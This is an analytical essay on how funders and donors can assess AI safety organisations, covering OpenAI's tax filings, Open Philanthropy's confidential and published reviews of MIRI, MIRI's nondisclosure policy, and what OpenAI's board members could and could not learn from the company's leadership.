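Companies posed a different problem. The reviewer could read papers from OpenAI and DeepMind and admired some of the research, but he doubted that individual donations could make an appreciable difference to either. He expected that the newly founded Anthropic would not need donations. He suggested that readers might want to work at these companies. More and more of the best research was moving into them, so each year he could assess a good deal of work that his readers could not usefully fund.

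He printed his decision in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. He wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were poor places to give that year, because they were for-profit companies, already had enough money for their plans, or "simply do not provide the level of disclosure required for evaluation". After six years of reviewing public evidence, he gave his money to the Long-Term Future Fund partly on the basis of private information. He wrote that the fund's public disclosure had been weak, but that what it had told him privately was adequate.

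### OpenAI's tax filings

American charities must file a public annual tax return, Form 990, which lists their income, spending, grants, assets and the pay of senior people. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed one for every year since 2016, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the main figures.

Expenses at OpenAI's nonprofit rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $51.5 million in 2018, then fell to $3.3 million in 2019. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes this as a significant scaling back of the nonprofit's activities after OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit did shrink, but much of OpenAI's research had moved to the company, so a donor who looked only at the nonprofit's total expenses might have wrongly thought that the research had collapsed.

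The pay figures show work moving out of the nonprofit. John Schulman, a senior researcher, earned $541,667 from the nonprofit in 2018. In 2019 he earned $216,667 from it and $250,265 from related organisations. The same return contains a wage line of minus $1.3 million, which makes little sense unless somebody was reimbursing the nonprofit for its staff. OpenAI's 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* supports that reading, since it states that the for-profit partnership had to reimburse the nonprofit for certain research expenses. The drop in spending therefore probably reflects bookkeeping as well as a real transfer of work.

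By 2024 the charity mainly made grants and had one employee. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year reports grants of $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists among them $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley.

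The 2024 return also has a section for the charity's accomplishments, where OpenAI listed the company's video generator, Sora, and a cheaper language model, o1-mini, alongside safety research. The charity spent $7.67 million on its programmes that year, all but about $62,000 of it on grants to others. The company must have paid for nearly everything else on the list. The return does not include the company's accounts, so a funder could not use it to compare the cost of OpenAI's safety research with the cost of its products.

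The asset figures are more misleading still. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million. A year later its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The increase overstates how much richer the charity became, because it already controlled the company in 2024. It mentioned an interest in the company in the text of that year's return, but seems to have carried it on its books at little or nothing until a restructuring in October 2025 gave it a defined stake. Anyone relying on the 2024 balance sheet would have missed by far the charity's most valuable asset.

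EconoTimes puts the foundation's grants for 2025 at about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its holdings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) also notes how small the grants were relative to the foundation's stake. The ratio is a little unfair, because the foundation acquired its defined stake only in October and can't easily sell the shares to fund grants. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on holdings of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from that rule because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons set out in Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* In March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. Donors will be able to check that pledge against its returns,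 but not quickly, since Sam Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, nearly 11 months after the year ended. On the form, OpenAI also answered "no" to whether an independent auditor had examined the nonprofit's accounts, alone or as part of a group.

Even better accounts would not show whether an AI developer's products do good or harm, which matters most. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press that tax forms are poorly suited to OpenAI. He considers asking "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned" as important as the usual question of whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. The good or harm done by OpenAI's models could far outweigh the effect of a few billion dollars in well-chosen grants. It is also hard to tell from the charity's accounts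 how much influence it has over the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, complains that much of the relevant information is not public.

### Why a permanent evaluator is hard to run

GiveWell has staff to do this work for global health, but one man did the AI safety reviews in his spare time. By 2021 he was spending more of that time collecting information and less thinking, and he was looking for a research assistant. General charity raters do not make up for this lack of staff. Charity Navigator's page *Openai Inc* carries a "Proceed with Caution" notice based on press reports, including one about a Californian investigation into OpenAI's restructuring. The notice may alert donors to a legal dispute, but it does not help them judge safety research.

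A GiveWell for AI safety is hard to sustain, likely for several reasons. An evaluator cannot quickly show that its advice was good, because results take years to appear. The largest funders have their own staff and publish little of their reasoning, so an outside evaluator mainly advises smaller donors. Independence is also a problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the field's money that almost anyone able to assess it or its grantees had taken its money or might want to.

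Someone at Manifund, a platform where charitable projects raise money from the public, tried a small version anyway and described the result in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*. The author spent about 20 hours over a week thinking about the marginal impact of a donation to each organisation. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to assess, even though the trial left out companies. The author sorted them into three groups: "guarding" (tests, audits and policies that stop developers from releasing unsafe models), "robustness" (techniques that make the models themselves safer), and organisations that support the other two. The trial then concentrated on robustness work aimed at AI far more capable than people, because the author thought this work was the hardest for outsiders to understand and had been neglected by other evaluators.

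A web search produced 13 such organisations, of which six were publicly asking for donations. Five of the six had fewer than ten full-time staff. The author could not take the method further because they did not know how to rank the six. Two of them were on the list only because they had tried to raise money on Manifund, so the search had probably missed others. The author expected that after 100 hours of work they would write something quite different, and the trial is better evidence of what a donor can do in a week than of what a well-funded evaluator could do.

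The trial identified a form of adverse selection that particularly affects small donors. Large funders may already have reviewed and rejected an organisation that asks the public for money. How much this should worry a donor depends on whether the large funders did review it. Suppose that 60 out of 200 organisations deserve funding, and that a large foundation funds 80% of the deserving ones it reviews and 10% of the others. If it has reviewed all 200, it has funded 48 of the deserving organisations and 14 of the rest. Only 12 of the remaining 138 deserve funding, or about 9%. If it has reviewed a random half of the field, 36 of the remaining 169 deserve funding, or 21%. An organisation that the foundation has never reviewed still has a 30% chance of deserving funding.

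Knowing whether an organisation has applied elsewhere, and what happened, is therefore more useful to a donor than spending another hour on its website, but donors often can't find this out. The author could not tell why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, one of the 13, but not others on the list, some of which might never have applied. The director of another group, which Open Philanthropy had turned down, claimed not to know its criteria. Timaeus is also a reason not to simply wait for the large funders, since Manifund had given it a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy did.

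The author proposed that organisations on Manifund explain why they had not found money elsewhere, and that other funders publish their criteria. Experts could also leave anonymous comments, including one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". Anonymity would let researchers criticise a project without offending colleagues, which the pseudonymous reviewer had been reluctant to do. It would also let people unfairly criticise their competitors, so Manifund would verify the experts' identities before hiding their names.

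## Expert review of technical work, published and confidential

The donor who reviewed the field every year generally did not check the proofs in the papers he read, and MIRI kept most of its research private. A funder with more money can hire experts to check the proofs, and a developer may show a few of them work it won't publish. Open Philanthropy tried both with MIRI in 2016 and published enough about the review for other funders to learn from it.

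### How the 2016 review worked

Open Philanthropy had talked informally with MIRI for years but still found its research hard to judge. MIRI worked outside universities on problems that often fell between academic subfields, so few people had the background to assess its work. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, was mathematics about how an ideal reasoner should think. MIRI hoped it would help people design advanced AI systems whose reasoning they could understand.

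Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty, which one reviewer explained with the digits of π. Standard probability theory gives the statement "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed. But nobody has calculated it, so one in ten seems the sensible estimate. MIRI wanted a general theory of such estimates.

MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the foundation's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because the foundation wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. Leaving out older work also made it less likely that Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisers, would judge research he had helped with.

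Four of the results had been written up. The "reflection" paper presented software that lets a proof-checking system reason about proofs made by systems much like itself. The "coherence" paper gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. The "delays" paper was about learning to predict the results of computations that may take a very long time. The fourth was an unfinished draft on approximating probabilities.

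The foundation had four technical advisers, all AI researchers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of these reviewers read each paper except the reflection paper, which only one read because it was particularly hard to find people with the right background.

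The two groups answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, set them out in an email reproduced in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning. The advisers judged how much the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This division made sense because a mathematician can judge whether a proof is hard without an opinion about AI risk.

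Logical induction, the fifth result, combined ideas from the coherence and delays papers. When the foundation was hiring outside reviewers, MIRI had not written the result up and asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. MIRI presented it to them in person, and each wrote a review. MIRI thought it more impressive than its older work, but the foundation said it would remain very uncertain about that until it had a written version to study.

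Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme and how it related to AI safety, and had many conversations with its staff. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, the foundation's executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers thought

Overall, the reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Based on the advisers' discussion of its total volume, the foundation compared it with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would get much further in that time. The comparison covers only five results, chosen partly because newer staff had produced them, so it is less damning than it sounds for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015.

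Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much reviewers' opinions differed. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. One reviewer of the delays paper thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other, who found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. For the reflection paper, the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

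A funder who had asked only how difficult the reflection paper was would have been impressed. One adviser thought it looked like the best MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. Another considered it about as promising as other safety research. Both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, so no reviewer claimed to be able to judge both the paper's mathematics and its usefulness.

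The larger worry was relevance, since the advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation called its low opinion of the programme's potential particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the programme could be valuable if researchers pursued them well.

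### Why the foundation gave money anyway

The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal.

The foundation gave MIRI any money at all partly because it doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The foundation suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply, but he had also written a paper with MIRI researchers the year before. People who understand unusual research well have often worked with the people who do it, which can make their reviews both better informed and less independent.

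The foundation had other reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. The foundation valued having some people concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. Part of the grant was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

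The foundation thought it could make a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 to signal its attitude. It seems to have decided against funding rapid growth because of the technical review, but to have given something because of MIRI's history and the foundation's own uncertainty. Another funder that accepted every review could reasonably have given nothing.

### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

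Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them and to say which outcomes he should treat as informative. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied with rough probabilities that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Favourable: an important milestone |
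| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proofs; little added to existing knowledge |
| Unfinished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Reviews unpublished; very mixed, counting the advisers' |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be excited, and he foresaw the complaint that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications. But the reflection paper did better than he expected, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in the delays paper incorrect. The reviewer who found gaps in the proof suspected that MIRI could repair it with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI added clarifications, so the review improved the paper whether or not it changed MIRI's opinion of its programme.

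Soares argued that the reviewers had looked at the wrong thing. He agreed that neither the coherence paper nor the delays paper was especially compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them because each described a desirable property of good reasoning, and the obvious ways of achieving the two properties were incompatible. Working on that conflict had led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers never saw. Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result. He had also listed a game theory paper, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a "good" from outsiders, but it was not among the five results in the review.

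Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in an email the foundation received before the reviews. He thought that progress in AI safety mostly meant getting clearer about a problem, and that the best solutions would have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. In his view, an impressive proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused. If so, a review that measures difficulty provides little evidence for or against MIRI. A funder who hears this argument should ask what would count as failure. Soares partly answered this when he wrote that outsiders could better judge MIRI's intuitions as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

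### Could the reviews have changed anyone's mind?

How much a lukewarm review should count depends on how often valuable research gets one. Suppose a funder is 30% confident that a programme is valuable. Soares believed in his programme and still gave the coherence paper an 80% chance of a "bad" or "meh", so take 80% as the chance that valuable work gets a poor reception. Suppose that work of little value gets one 95% of the time. After a poor review, the funder's confidence should be

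(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27

After a good review, it should be

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.63

On these assumptions, a good review should raise the funder's confidence a great deal, while a poor one should hardly lower it. If experts are better at recognising valuable work and receive it poorly only 40% of the time, a poor review should lower the funder's confidence to 15%. The foundation reported MIRI's warning that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The foundation saw no better method, and it did not measure how often good work of this sort gets a poor review. A funder could try to find out by giving reviewers a few similar, anonymised papers from other groups, choosing papers whose value is already clearer.

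Hiring more reviewers would not have fixed this. If eight computer scientists are unimpressed because they all find the motivation strange, a funder learns little more from eight reviews than from one.

Soares, at MIRI, traced most of the disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought it would be very hard to make AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. An expert can't settle either question by reading five papers, so MIRI could accept many of the reviewers' specific criticisms and still keep its programme. The foundation was more open to changing its position, and had said it would probably increase its support if it saw a stronger argument for the research.

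### The 2017 renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy refused to give MIRI a sum close to $1.25 million. About a year later, in 2017, it gave MIRI that much annually, for a total of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, a result MIRI had by then made public. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The foundation had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical overall because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had more reason to believe that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had by then made several other grants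 in the field.

Logical induction, the result MIRI thought most impressive, was the one no outsider had reviewed in 2016. MIRI had asked for confidentiality, and however reasonable that request was, it kept the result from people who might have vouched for it. Perhaps an outside reader would have been equally enthusiastic then, and the first grant would have been larger.

The foundation published nine external and adviser reviews in full to explain its $500,000 grant, but for the much larger renewal it published a short description of one reviewer. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, by a philosopher of science, criticizes this. When the philosopher asked the foundation for its criteria, it replied by email that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or name the reviewer. The philosopher also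 objected that MIRI had not published the logical induction paper in a peer-reviewed journal and that the renewal was more than double a typical starting grant from the European Research Council, and argued that a panel should have made the assessment.

The size comparison is weak, because a European starting grant supports one researcher's project and MIRI was a whole organisation. Anonymity is also normal in peer review. The missing reasoning is a more serious problem. Other experts could read the logical induction paper, but they could not tell which of its merits had persuaded the foundation, or argue that the reviewer had overrated them.

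A panel is not obviously better when few people understand the subject, since an average can drown out the one member who does. The foundation was also betting on a small chance of a very large benefit, and one well-informed enthusiast is better evidence of that than a lukewarm committee. But a funder who keeps looking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. If a piece of research is mediocre and each of 12 experts independently has a 10% chance of loving it, the chance that at least one does is

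1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72

A rave review from the only expert consulted is much stronger evidence than the same review from the twelfth one consulted. The foundation's description of its earlier search suggests that it had consulted a fair number of people, but donors who wanted to rely on the review needed to know how many, and the foundation could have told them without identifying anyone.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

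MIRI had begun a different line of research by then. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) told donors that MIRI was starting to explore new directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

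His argument about information hazards depended on what sort of knowledge the research would produce. He gave the example of interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, which makes computing more reliable but not faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory, however, was central to the invention of modern machine learning, even though people can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own insights would resemble, so it preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

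Several of his other reasons had nothing to do with hazards. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share what they said. Soares also doubted that outsiders gained much from MIRI's early work, which he compared to Faraday's notebooks before Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. That doubt is slightly at odds with the fear that the same work might help people build dangerous AI, but both can be right, since an idea can be useless now and lead to something dangerous in ten years. Still, a donor could fairly ask how much of the secrecy was about danger and how much was about convenience.

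Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less feedback from other scientists, and would have more trouble raising money, because donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. He thought the policy had become workable partly because funding seemed less of a constraint than before. The foundation's three-year grant had probably helped with that.

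Donors kept giving to MIRI after the announcement. A fundraiser that opened a few days later raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. This doesn't show how the policy affected donations, since nobody knows what the same people would have given without it. Institutions also kept giving. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two-thirds of the money listed, when most donors could see little of the work they were funding.

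### What outsiders could have known before December 2020

In that December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. One reason was that MIRI thought it was moving too slowly to finish before someone built AGI. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff still hoped to rescue the work. MIRI decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter and said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid.

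The failure of the newer research does not prove the 2016 reviewers right, because they had assessed Agent Foundations. MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure, since hardly anyone outside could have contradicted a more positive account.

Attentive donors had a warning a year earlier, in December 2019, when MIRI wrote that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Disappointing results after two or three years of difficult basic research are compatible with eventual success, so the statement was a reason to ask questions but not necessarily to stop giving. MIRI's published papers were little help in judging its progress, since it acknowledged that they were unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

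A trusted reviewer with inside access could probably have told donors more, and sooner. When MIRI advertised for staff in 2018, it promised computer science work with clear feedback, such as whether code passed its checks or whether the team had found a proof. Each year, a reviewer could have asked which of these milestones the team had expected to reach and which it had reached, then reported the counts without describing any ideas. The policy would have permitted this, because it allowed MIRI to share findings with selected groups, and MIRI had shown Dewey and Christiano a confidential result in 2016. A low count might have helped donors decide whether to keep funding the research, though it would not have explained why the research was failing.

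### Designing a confidential review

The funder and the developer should choose the sample together, because a developer choosing alone will send its best work. The foundation's preferences in 2016 helped it judge newer staff, but the final sample left out the paper that Soares thought most likely to impress outsiders. As a compromise, the developer could list every result since the last review, giving secret ones neutral titles, then pick half of the sample and let the funder draw the rest at random. Before anyone reads the work, the developer should say which results only make sense together, and both sides should write down what they expect the reviewers to conclude and what would change their own minds. Beckstead's request for predictions was one of the best features of the 2016 review, but it would have been more useful if Soares had given one set of probabilities assuming MIRI's programme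 was valuable and another assuming it was not.

No single reviewer is likely to be expert, familiar with AI safety and independent. It is more realistic to do as the foundation did and ask different people different questions, then have someone like Dewey spend a few weeks connecting the answers. Christiano's deeper knowledge was too useful to ignore, but a funder with such an adviser could ask them to present the best case for the research and leave the verdict to people with no ties to the developer. At least one reader of a secret result should be an outside specialist whom the developer accepts, since the two people who saw logical induction in 2016 were a staff member and a past collaborator.

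Secrecy limits what reviewers can tell the funder, but they can answer fixed questions without giving the idea away:

- Does the result exist, and does it do what the developer claims?
- How long would a capable researcher in the field need to reproduce it?
- Is it relevant to safety, and on what assumptions about future AI?
- Would publishing it plausibly help someone build more dangerous systems?
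- How does the past year's progress compare with what the developer predicted at the start of it?

Reviewers can read the result in the developer's office without taking copies away. If the developer refuses even this, the funder has learned something, though not necessarily that the research is bad. The developer may honestly believe that telling even one more person is too risky, particularly if the obvious reviewers work for its competitors. The funder then faces the dilemma over paying for secret work again, and should probably give the developer's claim little weight.

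A good review takes a lot of time. Dewey's 100 hours were about two and a half weeks of full-time work, not counting the time spent by the other reviewers or MIRI's staff. Small donors cannot repeat that for every organisation, but several could share the cost of a review, and anyone can use it once it is public. At a minimum, a funder should publish the questions, how it chose the reviewers and how many it asked, their conflicts of interest and the spread of their opinions, including the unfavourable ones. The developer should be able to check the text for errors and secrets first. MIRI did so in 2016, and the published page still included criticism of its research and accusations of unprofessional behaviour by some of its staff.

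Before a reviewer starts work, the funder should also get permission to publish an anonymous version of the review. Three of the four advisers agreed to this in 2016. The reviewer who mattered most in 2017 did not, so donors who wanted to know why MIRI had received $3.75 million had to rely on the foundation's own explanation.

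## Inside information from board seats, personal ties and specialist funds

A board member can question a developer for years, while expert reviewers see a sample of its work once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made an unusually large grant to OpenAI mainly to get a seat on its board.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI was still a charity when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation replied with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money alone to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

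The foundation wanted to get close to organisations that employed top scientists, were advancing AI research and were explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution). It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Somebody inside could encourage safety research there and help make it respectable elsewhere. The foundation was also paying partly for information, because it expected to understand AI research better and so choose its other grants better.

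Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. The weekly visits were sensible, because a director who only attends board meetings hears mostly from the chief executive.

The foundation thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted its description best. A third company, Vicarious, might also have fitted, but it published substantially less about its research and progress, and the foundation did not feel it knew enough to be confident. A funder should learn most from a board seat at a company that publishes little, but it needs some public evidence to decide where a seat is worth having.

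The foundation also set out in advance the questions it would ask about the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the foundation's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks or the foundation's involvement was helping it to do so. Few funders publicly commit to such questions, but outsiders could at best answer only the one about OpenAI's standing in the field.

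### What other donors learned from the seat

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, though the exact date is unknown. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that he cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother Dario. Most of OpenAI's safety team had left around December 2020, so Karnofsky may have remained a director for much of a year while his family set up a competitor. A donor judging how well OpenAI handled this would need to know whether he stayed out of discussions involving Anthropic.

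When someone in an online discussion asked what the foundation had done with its influence, nobody pointed to a published review. One participant remembered a member of the foundation's staff saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from describing. A donor can do little with a second-hand report of unnamed changes, even though it may well be true. Another participant, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the foundation had wanted to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable.

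A nonprofit's director legally owes care and loyalty to the nonprofit, not to the funder who asked for the seat, and normally has to keep its secrets. Karnofsky could use what he saw to form his own opinions, but he could not publish it for other donors. They could only watch what the foundation did next, which was hard to interpret. OpenAI had set up a for-profit business by the time the three years ended, so a decision not to renew could have meant either that the foundation was disappointed or that OpenAI no longer needed the money.

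In 2017, the foundation could have asked for permission to publish short answers to its own follow-up questions. OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the page announcing the grant, so the two sides had a way to agree on wording. OpenAI might have removed anything interesting, but donors would at least have known whether the three-year review took place and whether the foundation was satisfied.

### Whether the grant helped or harmed

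The grant was big enough to matter if OpenAI could not have replaced it. At $10 million a year, it was about a fifth of what OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2018. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early backer, put in $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. The grant paid for 30 draws. For a lab with no other money, the chance of at least one success would be

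1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26

A lab that could already afford 100 draws would have a 63% chance without the grant and 73% with it. The more money OpenAI had from others, the less the grant could have sped it up.

The participant who had talked to Karnofsky thought this was a bad analogy. He had seen investors fund a pure research company based on a good story and small milestones, and he thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. He was very sceptical that the grant had accelerated OpenAI and hoped it had done the opposite. When asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could easily get the money elsewhere, he said that young organisations routinely offer seats to major backers and do not see it as a major sacrifice. If he is right, the critics have less reason to worry about acceleration, but the foundation may also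 have bought less power than one would expect for $30 million.

The grant could have sped up AI by looking like an endorsement, as well as by providing money. One defender of the grant guessed that people with safety motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The defender did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there, and still considered it good because of the influence it brought. If the grant was responsible for 2% of a two-year acceleration, it brought advanced AI forward by about two weeks, which could easily exceed the effect of the money. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether making OpenAI slightly more careful was worth the acceleration.

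Critics also call the grant's effect on governance underwhelming, because OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and failed. A defender replied that for a few days it was quite plausible that Altman would stay out, and that the grant would then have looked very different. The board's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether buying the seat was a reasonable bet in 2017, though it is better evidence about what directors can find out.

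### What OpenAI's directors did not know

When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy and had joined the board in September 2021, around the time Karnofsky resigned.

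Toner described the board's position in a podcast interview, excerpted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to her, Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. This last claim is the most serious for a funder who wants a board seat for safety reasons.

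McCauley, a director since 2018, gave similar evidence in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had joined cautiously optimistic because OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure, but that structure only worked if the leaders kept the board informed.

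Senior managers may also have lacked reliable information. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. She also said he had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). An executive who believed such a statement would have given a wrong answer in good faith to a director who asked about the model.

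Most of these accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that under cross-examination Altman mostly asked Musk's lawyer to direct him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to profit, so a funder cannot learn from the dismissal who was right about the board.

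OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, had replied to Toner in 2024 by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That conclusion is compatible with Toner's account. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow its work. They may have had no particular evidence that the products were dangerous and still have concluded that they could not find out whether they were. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report, so donors could not check what the firm wrote about her specific claims.

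Taylor also pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Toner attributes this partly to a belief that the company would otherwise collapse and partly to fear of retaliation. Some employees were also about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares. A petition signed under those conditions shows that staff wanted the company to survive, but it gives a funder little evidence about whether its chief executive was honest with the board.

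The directors' best information came from colleagues who chose to go around the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He spent months gathering evidence. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms under oath that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with screenshots. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives began telling the directors about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. By then she had been on the board for two years and McCauley for almost five.

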